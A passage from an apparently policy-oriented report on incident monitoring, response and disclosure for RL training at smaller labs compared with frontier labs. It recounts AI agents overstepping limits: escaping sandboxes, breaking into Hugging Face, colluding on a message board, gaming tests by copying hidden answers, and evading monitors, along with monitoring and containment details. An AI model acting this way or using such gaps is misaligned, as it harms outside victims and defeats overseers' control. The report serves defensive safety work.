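*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, warns that an agent training on a live website could take "an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." Training runs continue through nights and weekends, but a 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. If four people split the remaining 128 hours, each would be on call for 32 hours on top of their normal work, and no research group is likely to arrange this. A two-day run that starts on a Friday evening can finish before anyone looks at it.

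If a doctoral student sets up the alerts, the emails probably go to that student and may continue after the student graduates. The next student inherits exceptions that somebody added to silence false alarms, with no record of why each one was added. Sending alerts to a shared channel helps only if somebody has the job of reading it.

A university usually has a central security team, which may well notice a problem first, as Alibaba Cloud did. But unless the group has told the team beforehand, it won't know that the traffic came from a training run or who can stop the run, and it might reasonably assume that someone had broken into the machine.

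At night, an automatic pause is the realistic substitute for a person. DeepSeek's platform can already freeze sandboxes and resume them later without losing the agents' work, although Huang and colleagues built this for interruptions to GPU jobs, not for emergencies. A small group could have an alarm pause the run until morning, though some GPUs would sit idle. This is sensible if the alarm goes off once a month, but 128 false alerts in two days would pause the run so often that it would make little progress.

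### Network alarms first, transcripts second

The main argument for starting with the network is that a group can write a few alarms that should almost never go off in a healthy run, such as alarms for an attempt to reach another machine on the internal network or a request for the cloud provider's credentials. These alarms require few resources, cover every episode and are rare enough to justify pausing the run when one goes off. They also concern the most urgent harm, since an agent may be attacking a stranger's server at that moment, while a falsified score can wait until Monday.

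The rules need some care because an agent in a closed sandbox will repeatedly try to install packages, and each blocked attempt is normal. An alarm for every blocked connection would be as useless as a bad transcript monitor.

Telemetry misses harm done inside permitted channels. DeepSeek's agents fetched answers through package services they had permission to use, and the agent that installed a newer pytest would have looked normal on any network with access to Python packages. An agent that edits its own tests or reads the repository's history creates no network traffic. Zhang and colleagues used both fixed rules and model-based checks of the code to detect the harms in their experiments. Most of those harms took place inside the machine.

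The objection is right, and it matters more as the allowlist gets longer. If an agent runs in a sealed sandbox, the harm that telemetry misses mostly stays inside the experiment, and weekly transcript reviews can find it before the group releases the model. But nearly everything an agent might do to a stranger on the live web goes through a permitted channel, so a group that trains a web-browsing agent can't treat transcript checks as optional.

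Groups can also make those checks more effective by using telemetry to choose which transcripts to read. Suppose five episodes in a run are harmful. A random 1% sample, with a monitor that detects 80% of harm, has about a 4% chance of catching at least one. Suppose instead that the group reads the 1% of episodes with the most unusual network or processor use, and that half of the harmful ones are among them. For those five episodes, $f$ is effectively 50%, and the chance rises to about 92%. The group should still read some transcripts at random, because an agent that cheats through a permitted channel may not look unusual.

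## What do they do after an incident?

Smaller labs have published very little about what they do once an alarm turns out to be real. The ROME team changed its training data and DeepSeek tightened its platform, but neither account includes a procedure for the next incident. The best public record of a smaller organisation's response comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because Hugging Face hadn't trained the agents, its account doesn't cover what to do about the model. OpenAI's account does, but OpenAI has resources that no university group can match.

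Most of the steps are the same as after any computer intrusion, though a lab that trains agents must also decide whether to keep the model. The main difference is that the model itself may be the source of the intrusion, in which case the problem can recur as soon as the lab restarts the run.

### Stopping the run

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the company's research network on 27 June. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents had overloaded an internal package server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed its evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day agents had reached the internet another way.

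Repairing the known hole helps less here than after an ordinary break-in, because the restarted run makes many new attempts against the repaired system, with the same incentive as before. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A small group could adopt the same rule with little disruption. Leaving 16 GPUs idle for a night wastes about 200 GPU-hours, which is annoying but rarely a serious loss.

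Closing the sandboxes does not fully stop a run. The trainer may have finished episodes waiting in a queue, and if it keeps going, it will reinforce whatever behavior earned a reward in them. Stolen keys and programs that the agent started on other machines can also outlast the model. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to regain administrator access. Retiring the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

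The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to stop ongoing harm first and to choose reversible containment. For a training run, that means blocking all outgoing traffic and freezing the sandboxes rather than deleting them, which would destroy their files and memory. If the software can't freeze them, the group can cut the network, copy the files and then shut everything down.

### Preserving the evidence and finding the cause

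Investigators of an agent incident need the whole sequence of events. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to decide what a report should contain when someone attacks an agent, and suggest that much of it would also apply when the agent causes the harm. They want the report to include the agent's messages, tool use, permissions and every read from or write to its memory. They also warn that clocks on different machines may show different times, which matters when a team has to match firewall alerts to episodes, as the ROME team did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds the web pages and other outside material that the model read, and recommends keeping complete logs for a set period that the lab can extend if it needs to investigate.

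Because the model keeps changing during a training run, the log should also identify which version wrote each command. The lab has to save that version before the training software overwrites it, since such software often keeps only the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

Transcripts take up little enough storage that a small group can keep them all. A university-sized run of 128,000 episodes, each about 90,900 tokens long, produces about 11.6 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 47 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Checkpoints take more space. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a small group can't keep hundreds of checkpoints, but it can keep one from each day and every version involved in an alert.

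Unlike the victim of an ordinary intrusion, a lab with these records has a copy of the suspected intruder. It can run the saved model and the version from before RL on the same task in a sealed sandbox. If both misbehave, RL probably didn't create the problem. If the behaviour disappears when the lab rebuilds the task image from clean sources, the original image becomes the most likely cause.

The cause may well be a combination. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July incident with METR, found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually ones OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. If OpenAI had blamed only the model, it would have left the broken tasks in place for the next model. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says that standard incident-response frameworks don't deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.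 It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits AI with spotting the attack. The company uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and a connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. The later technical report seems to have been less flattering. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody prioritised them correctly or connected them in time.

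OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday. The agents therefore had about 58 hours, most of them over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion in a fairly conventional way. It cut off network access for the intruder, closed the two flaws that had let the intruder run code, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials, then others as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that they had taken over and used as a base. Recovering them was lucky, and other victims can't count on getting similar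 logs.

Those logs let Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in detail. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's report, which covers about 17,600 actions. That is too many for a small team to read by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face used language models. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its machines. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would normally take days.

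The analysis also affected the clean-up. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. A company that relied on that search could have left the other three-quarters in use.

Hugging Face concludes that defenders should have a capable open model ready before they need it, and *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) gives practical advice on setting one up. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the refusals are a real problem for anyone who has to read attack logs. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models. The programme is a reasonable alternative for a lab that applies before an incident.

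A lab that has just stopped a training run can use the idle GPUs to run a model for the analysis, although a group with four GPUs may have to use a smaller and less reliable one. The lab shouldn't use the model under investigation, or run the analysis on machines that the agent may have reached.

### Warning outsiders and publishing

The victim usually investigates an ordinary intrusion, but a lab whose agent gets out may be the source of an attack on someone who doesn't know where it came from. When Hugging Face published its first notice, it didn't know whose agents had broken in or which model they used. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental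 attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of the attack.

The two companies had each held part of the evidence for days. A lab should therefore warn outsiders before it is certain of the cause, and give them details they can search for, such as times, network addresses and the names of affected accounts. It may also have to warn people whom the agent never attacked directly. In updates to its public notice, OpenAI (2026) says that it contacted the owners of other services where agents had used exposed passwords, and told a software vendor about the flaws the agents had exploited.

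Hugging Face's publications are a good model for a small organisation because the first one came quickly and left questions open. Three days after the attack ended, the company said it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company then corrected the length it had given for the attack, its description of the datasets and, on 30 July, what it had written about third parties. University researchers are used to publishing once, after months of work, which does not suit a warning.

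### Can the lab keep the model?

The safest choice is to return to a checkpoint from before the trouble began, fix the task or sandbox, and train again, but it can be hard to tell when the trouble began. OpenAI has found that agents first wrote a file to its package server on 20 April, more than two months before the June alert. A lab that went back only to the day before its first alert could easily keep a habit the model had already learned. OpenAI also reports that the agents that found a new way to exchange messages in July came from a model trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that training had taught them to look for such things.

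A lab might hope to test the model and keep it if it behaves. Suppose the model misbehaves in a share $p$ of episodes. The chance that $n$ independent test episodes show nothing is $(1-p)^n$, and getting this below 5% takes about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

episodes. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the lab needs about 3,000 clean tests. If the agent misbehaved once in a run of 26,000 episodes, it needs about 78,000, or three times the original run. Testing can therefore show that a model still has a bad habit much more easily than it can show that a rare one has gone.

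Smaller labs can retrain a model more easily after an incident. Repeating one of the Allen Institute's one- or two-day runs would be cheap compared with retraining a frontier model or Moonshot's largest model. But an open-weight developer has to decide whether to retrain before anyone downloads a copy.

Copies of a model are hard to find, even inside one company. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the affected family of models and locking away the parameters. Six days later, it found another checkpoint still running. It also stopped training models derived from the one responsible. In a university group, copies may be in several students' folders, and transcripts from the bad run may already be in the next model's training data. The group should seal one copy of the model as evidence and remove the others.

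### Where a small group can report

A university researcher would normally start with the campus security team, which can block traffic and knows whom else to tell. Such teams do follow agent incidents. Bournemouth University CERT's *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* relayed the July news to its readers, as did *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team. It is less clear whether either team would know what to do if a researcher reported that their own model had broken into another system.

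The two best-known public collections of AI incidents get their reports from different sources. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers "near harm" as well as harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's monitor collects reports from the news media. It counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and as a "hazard" if it could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* classifies the Kimi K3 test as a hazard. The monitor can therefore include a near miss, but only after a journalist has written about it.

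| Channel | What it takes | Near misses | Confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus security team | Security problems involving university systems | Usually at the team's discretion | Mostly, though the university may have to tell others |
| Cloud provider | Attacks on its service or from its machines | Only if they involve its service | Usually, but it may suspend the account |
| National cyber agency | Cyber incidents, under rules that vary by country | Varies | Often, within legal limits |
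| OECD monitor | News coverage | Yes, as hazards | No |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public | Yes, as near harm | No, its entries are public |

None of these is designed for a group that wants to report privately that its agent nearly escaped. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses separately whether countries' reporting systems cover near misses, so a country can have an official channel for AI incidents that excludes near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a government-run system that could keep developers' reports confidential. Some laws now require reports of the most serious events, but a blocked connection in a university sandbox falls far below their thresholds.

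### Why so few incidents become public

A group gains little by reporting an incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that voluntary databases offer no incentive to contribute and that worries about private data may put people off. An incident also makes the group look careless, even if the group found it mainly because it was looking for problems. For academics, an incident can cast doubt on a paper's results, and a public report during anonymous peer review could reveal who wrote the paper.

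Legal exposure may be the strongest reason not to disclose an incident. Schneier asks why OpenAI hasn't faced charges under the main American law against computer intrusion, and a professor who has read that question will probably call a lawyer first after an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies tend to bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Lawyers may serve their client well by advising secrecy, but other labs with the same flaw then don't hear about it.

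The startups that disclosed incidents in 2026 were mostly reporting on somebody else's model. Frontier Security reported on Moonshot's, and Hugging Face on agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. Modal, a startup that rents out sandboxes, confirmed that those agents had used a sandbox that one of its customers had left open to anyone on the internet. Its technology chief told Reuters that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). No university seems to have published a report in 2025 or 2026 of its own agent harming an outsider during training. The nearest equivalents are the remarks about cheating in technical papers. There may have been no such incidents, but few groups have described any monitoring that would have detected one.

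Training incidents are also unusually easy to miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A training run has no customers to complain, so unless the agent disturbs a stranger or another user of the cluster, only the group can notice.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If each filter let through half the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would get into the database. Dramatic and novel events are much more likely to get through, so the news covers cryptocurrency mining but not crashed kernels.

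This is why nobody can calculate an incident rate from public records. Let $N$ be the number of episodes that labs run, $r$ the share that cause an incident, and $q$ the share of incidents that become public. The number of public incidents is then roughly

$$N \cdot r \cdot q,$$

and for smaller labs as a whole, $N$ and $q$ are both unknown. Ten public cases could mean ten incidents, if every one came to light, or 640 if one in 64 did. The trend is no more informative, because the July attack prompted people to look harder and journalists to write more, which would raise $q$ even if agents behaved exactly as before.

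Even the count of public cases is unreliable. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* combines events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot into one "incident", and the Kimi K3 test also has its own entry as a hazard. The software that wrote that entry placed the test in the UK, apparently because the sandbox software came from a British institute, but the company that ran the test is American.

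## How far does their practice fall short of frontier commitments?

The frontier labs' commitments are the obvious standard for smaller labs, but the most detailed ones about training are only months old. OpenAI published them in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its record since then has been mixed. A smaller lab can therefore fall well short of a frontier lab's promises and still roughly match its practice in some respects.

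### What the frontier labs promise

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's new rules. In its frontier research, the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output might compromise. It has designed its network controls so that an agent that takes over one program or supporting service can't reach the internet or other internal networks. It is also building automated tests in which its own models keep attacking these barriers. The strictest rules cover cybersecurity work and Astra, a family of models that may have reached the level of hacking skill OpenAI classes as "critical".

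Monitoring works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive systems, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which starts a 30-minute limit for dismissing the alert or pausing the run. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors first detect a concern, even if OpenAI meets both time limits.

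OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much compute as running the agents they monitor, not counting training. That means about one extra GPU for every five that run agents.

The monitoring rule covers all RL training and evaluations with tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most university groups train far weaker models, so the rule wouldn't apply to their runs even if OpenAI carried them out. The isolation rule has no stated threshold, although OpenAI wrote it for frontier research.

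OpenAI has since gone further in two publications. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to become a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined safeguards from research to release, including incident response and disclosure.

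The other frontier labs' best-known commitments deal more with what a finished model could do than with how to confine one still in training. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk threshold and to limit access to a few experts. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. None of these commitments is as specific about an ordinary training run as OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

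Anthropic may be ahead on outside review. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind or Meta has a comparable arrangement.

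### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's rules came out of an incident that began in training, two months before the attack. Many of the company's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package server that was connected to the internet.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server turned into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but the people who handled the server's failure in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The network scan in late June was another warning, but the on-call staff let the run continue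 after it.

In July, agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved one was therefore

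$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had got out of their sandboxes and hundreds took part in the attack. Some declined to join in. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but went ahead after another wrote "GO" on the message board.

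The agents also got deep into OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to tamper with the evidence. A small group runs the same risk if it keeps its logs in a folder the agent can edit.

The attack exposes a weakness in the private package mirror, which is otherwise a good compromise for small groups. The agents got out mainly through OpenAI's mirror because it could fetch things from the internet on request. A mirror is much safer if it is a fixed copy with no outside connection. Access to it should also be read-only, or agents may use it to leave messages for one another.

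### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is confident partly because it studied the same incident. Its investigators used hindsight to make their monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour before reviewing old runs with it. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had seen while improving the monitors.

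Better monitors wouldn't have been enough, because people at OpenAI saw warnings in May and June and let the work continue. The 30-minute rule addresses the June mistake more directly. Under it, the staff who traced the network scan would have had to pause the run unless they could show that the scan was harmless, which they couldn't have done because the scan was real.

A group of four has a small advantage here. The student who finds the message board can probably stop the run without asking anyone, and the other three will soon hear about it. At a company the size of OpenAI, information about an odd training run may never reach the people who deal with break-ins.

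Training also made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed past runs and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with one another without permission, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software it wasn't supposed to see, found a flaw in the testing set-up, copied the original and received a high score. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's agents have looked for much simpler versions of the same shortcut, so this behaviour isn't limited to frontier models.

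Small labs could apply at least one of OpenAI's findings at no cost. After the incident, the company measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and system prompt. Any group can add instructions about staying within the task. These may work less well on a weaker model, though, and RL will weaken their effect if agents are rewarded for ignoring them. The group should also remove impossible tasks, or reward the agent for reporting them.

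### Two pauses and another escape

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had also recently paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after seeing failures that its usual tests had missed.

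On 20 July, the company began requiring a microVM for every workload on the sandbox service involved in the attack. Moonshot, which had about 300 people, was ahead of OpenAI on this one point because it had already adopted microVMs for Kimi K3, which it released that month.

The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent working on a research question found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the August rules allowed 30 minutes.

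Nobody has explained publicly why the person who acknowledged the alert didn't stop the run sooner. Perhaps they assumed the shutdown had worked. A small lab that relies on an automatic pause at night should trigger it from time to time and check that the agents have stopped.

After an escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for a second time and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. Kahn notes that this was the first escape the company had reported since announcing its August controls. Its models resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

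The company then used its strongest models to attack the new set-up. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the findings. These are embarrassing, but such tests are meant to find flaws, and few organisations of any size have published anything similar. The findings are also a reason not to rely on a microVM alone.

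In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used as of July to monitor its internal agents. They described several ways an agent could avoid monitoring and said the system wasn't monitoring RL runs when the testing began. OpenAI had written in August that it was already monitoring many of its frontier RL runs before the attack. Both statements could be true if they concern different systems, but an outsider can't tell, which is a good argument for giving assessors access to the systems themselves.

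Outside access is limited. METR and Redwood's separate investigation of the July attack was supposed to last two days on OpenAI's premises, although the company invited them back twice for more data and experiments.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic has had similar trouble. In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude, its main model, had acted on real websites without permission, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

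Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One agent had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. *Fortune* reported that they objected less to the tip than to the two months Anthropic took to find and report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and better monitors than any smaller lab, yet both eventually cut off agents' access to the live internet, OpenAI for frontier training and Anthropic for its own tests. A small lab shouldn't assume that it can supervise agents on the live internet more successfully. Groups that train web-browsing agents may need that access, but coding agents can usually do without it.

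### What smaller labs have published

Several smaller developers have published safety commitments, though these cover training less fully than their titles suggest. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before and during training "as appropriate". That wording lets each company decide what to check and when. Mistral AI, a French open-weight developer, signed, as did China's Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories.

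In December 2024, DeepSeek joined a set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The 17 original signatories agreed to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about safety. These aims are broad and have no deadlines comparable to OpenAI's.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of open-weight models, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It may be the most developed Chinese framework, and it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, among other risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning. It is structured like the frontier labs' frameworks and shares their main limitation, which is that engineers can't use a capability threshold to decide whether a sandbox may contact GitHub.

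Startups can write such policies too. Magic, an American company that trains coding models, published one in 2024 that calls for tests for dangerous capabilities once its models score high enough on coding benchmarks. This suits a small company because it postpones expensive tests until they are needed, but it doesn't help with accidents, such as an agent crashing a kernel.

A lab's published framework is a poor guide to how well it confines its agents. Amazon published a frontier safety framework in 2025, but its engineers' training sandboxes shared a kernel and had no system-call filter. Readers can learn very little about DeepSeek's agents from its signature on the 2024 commitments, but its technical paper describes the barriers around them in detail. For assessing a smaller lab, the infrastructure paper is probably a better starting point than the safety policy.

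Most university groups have no safety framework of their own, and writing one modelled on the frontier labs' would not be worth a month of a doctoral student's time. A page stating what the agents may contact, who gets the alerts and when to stop a run would be more useful.

### Commitments and practice compared

In the table below, "reported" means a lab or an outside assessor has publicly described the commitment or practice. "Contradicted" means a later incident conflicts with the commitment, and "unknown" means there isn't enough public evidence to tell. The frontier columns mostly describe OpenAI because it has disclosed the most. For Google DeepMind and Meta, most entries on practice would be "unknown".

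| Area | Frontier commitment | Frontier practice | Smaller-lab practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Reported: stronger sandboxes for code that models write | Reported: microVMs since July, though OpenAI's own tests found escapes | Reported: varies from microVMs at Moonshot to no sandbox in some open code |
| Egress | Reported: one failure should not open the internet | Contradicted: a gap let an agent out in September | Reported: DeepSeek sets rules for each task, while some tools leave the network open |
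| Monitoring | Reported: all tool-using RL runs at or above Sol's capability | Reported: an alert within 15 minutes in September, after gaps earlier in the year | Reported: several groups look for cheating, but almost none describes security alerts |
| Incident response | Reported: pause unless staff can dismiss a grave alert in 30 minutes | Contradicted: a run continued for two and a half hours after an alert | Unknown: no known public procedure for training incidents |
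| Disclosure | Reported: part of OpenAI's November outline | Reported: delays from a few days to about three months | Reported: mostly short passages in technical papers |
| Outside review | Reported: assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported: METR and Redwood published weaknesses at OpenAI | Unknown: outsiders test released models, but no review of a training run is public |

A commitment marked "contradicted" in the table can still be useful. OpenAI's September alert came quickly enough to have limited the escape to less than an hour, and without the August rules there might have been no alert. OpenAI also has this entry partly because it made a public commitment. Smaller labs have no "contradicted" entries because they made no such commitments.

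The disclosure row needs similar care, because OpenAI has disclosed some incidents much faster than others. It published its account of the September escape within five days, but TechSpot reports that it did not tell the Australian government about a June breach of a Medicare website until September. Some of that delay was probably because the company was still searching its old records. KSL reports that OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. No smaller lab has published a comparable search of its past runs, so it is unclear how many of these labs' agents, if any, had been reading the answers.

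### Money, capability or neglect?

Small groups have fewer staff and less outside review because they have less money. They can't afford to keep safety, security and research teams on call all night or pay specialists for weeks of testing. After the July attack, OpenAI could hire CrowdStrike, a large security company, to check its findings, whereas a university might get a few hours from its own security staff.

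The cost of computing is a weaker excuse. A run the size of Amazon's uses 16 GPUs, and adding 20% for monitoring would take about three more, even if all 16 only ran the agent. The proportion could be higher for a small lab, because a group training an 8-billion-parameter agent may want a much larger model to monitor it, and that model could cost more to run than the agent. But the larger model doesn't need to check every token. Any lab can examine the internal activity of a model it trains, as OpenAI does with first-stage detectors that use little compute. The harder problem is finding enough examples of bad behaviour to train a detector.

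Pausing is also cheaper for a small lab. If 16 GPUs cost $3 an hour each, an illustrative figure, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $16,000. That could ruin a professor's budget for the term, but a group that rents its GPUs by the hour can give them back. The risk of missing a conference deadline may discourage pausing more than the expense does.

A university group that trains less capable agents does not need the most demanding defences, such as having frontier models attack its sandbox around the clock, unless it also runs a frontier model in that sandbox to produce training examples.

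DeepSeek and Moonshot won't have the excuse for much longer. OpenAI expects open models to soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the July attack. Sol was already in commercial use that month, so if the best open models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, some should match Sol by the middle of 2027. Developers need the stronger monitoring before they start training those models, because the message board at OpenAI appeared while the model responsible for most of the attack was still in training.

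Some precautions are useful at any level of capability and take days of work at most: closing an open network, keeping personal keys out of the sandbox, testing the automatic pause and writing down who may stop a run. If a lab hasn't taken them, the most likely explanation is neglect, although a group on a university cluster may lack permission to change the network. Evidence of neglect is patchy because few groups report whether they take these precautions. The clearest examples are the open repositories that Zhang and colleagues found running model-written code with no sandbox.

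Frontier labs make this kind of mistake too. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credential for the package server, and the agents used it to build the message board. TechSpot reports that another OpenAI agent published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof.

A four-person group can be excused for most of the missing monitoring because its agents are less capable, and for having no night shift because it lacks the money. Both excuses are weak for DeepSeek, given its funding and the size of its platform. DeepSeek has built better containment than many richer companies, and it could explain in a few published pages who watches its agents and when those people must stop a run.

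## Which laws and institutional rules apply to them?

The new AI laws cover very few smaller labs. California, New York and the European Union reserve their strictest duties for models trained with enormous computing power, and the EU also exempts most research before release. Older rules on hacking, personal data and shared computers apply to a lab of any size, although the people who wrote them weren't thinking of AI agents.

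### The American state laws

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the compute threshold as of October 2025.

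Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

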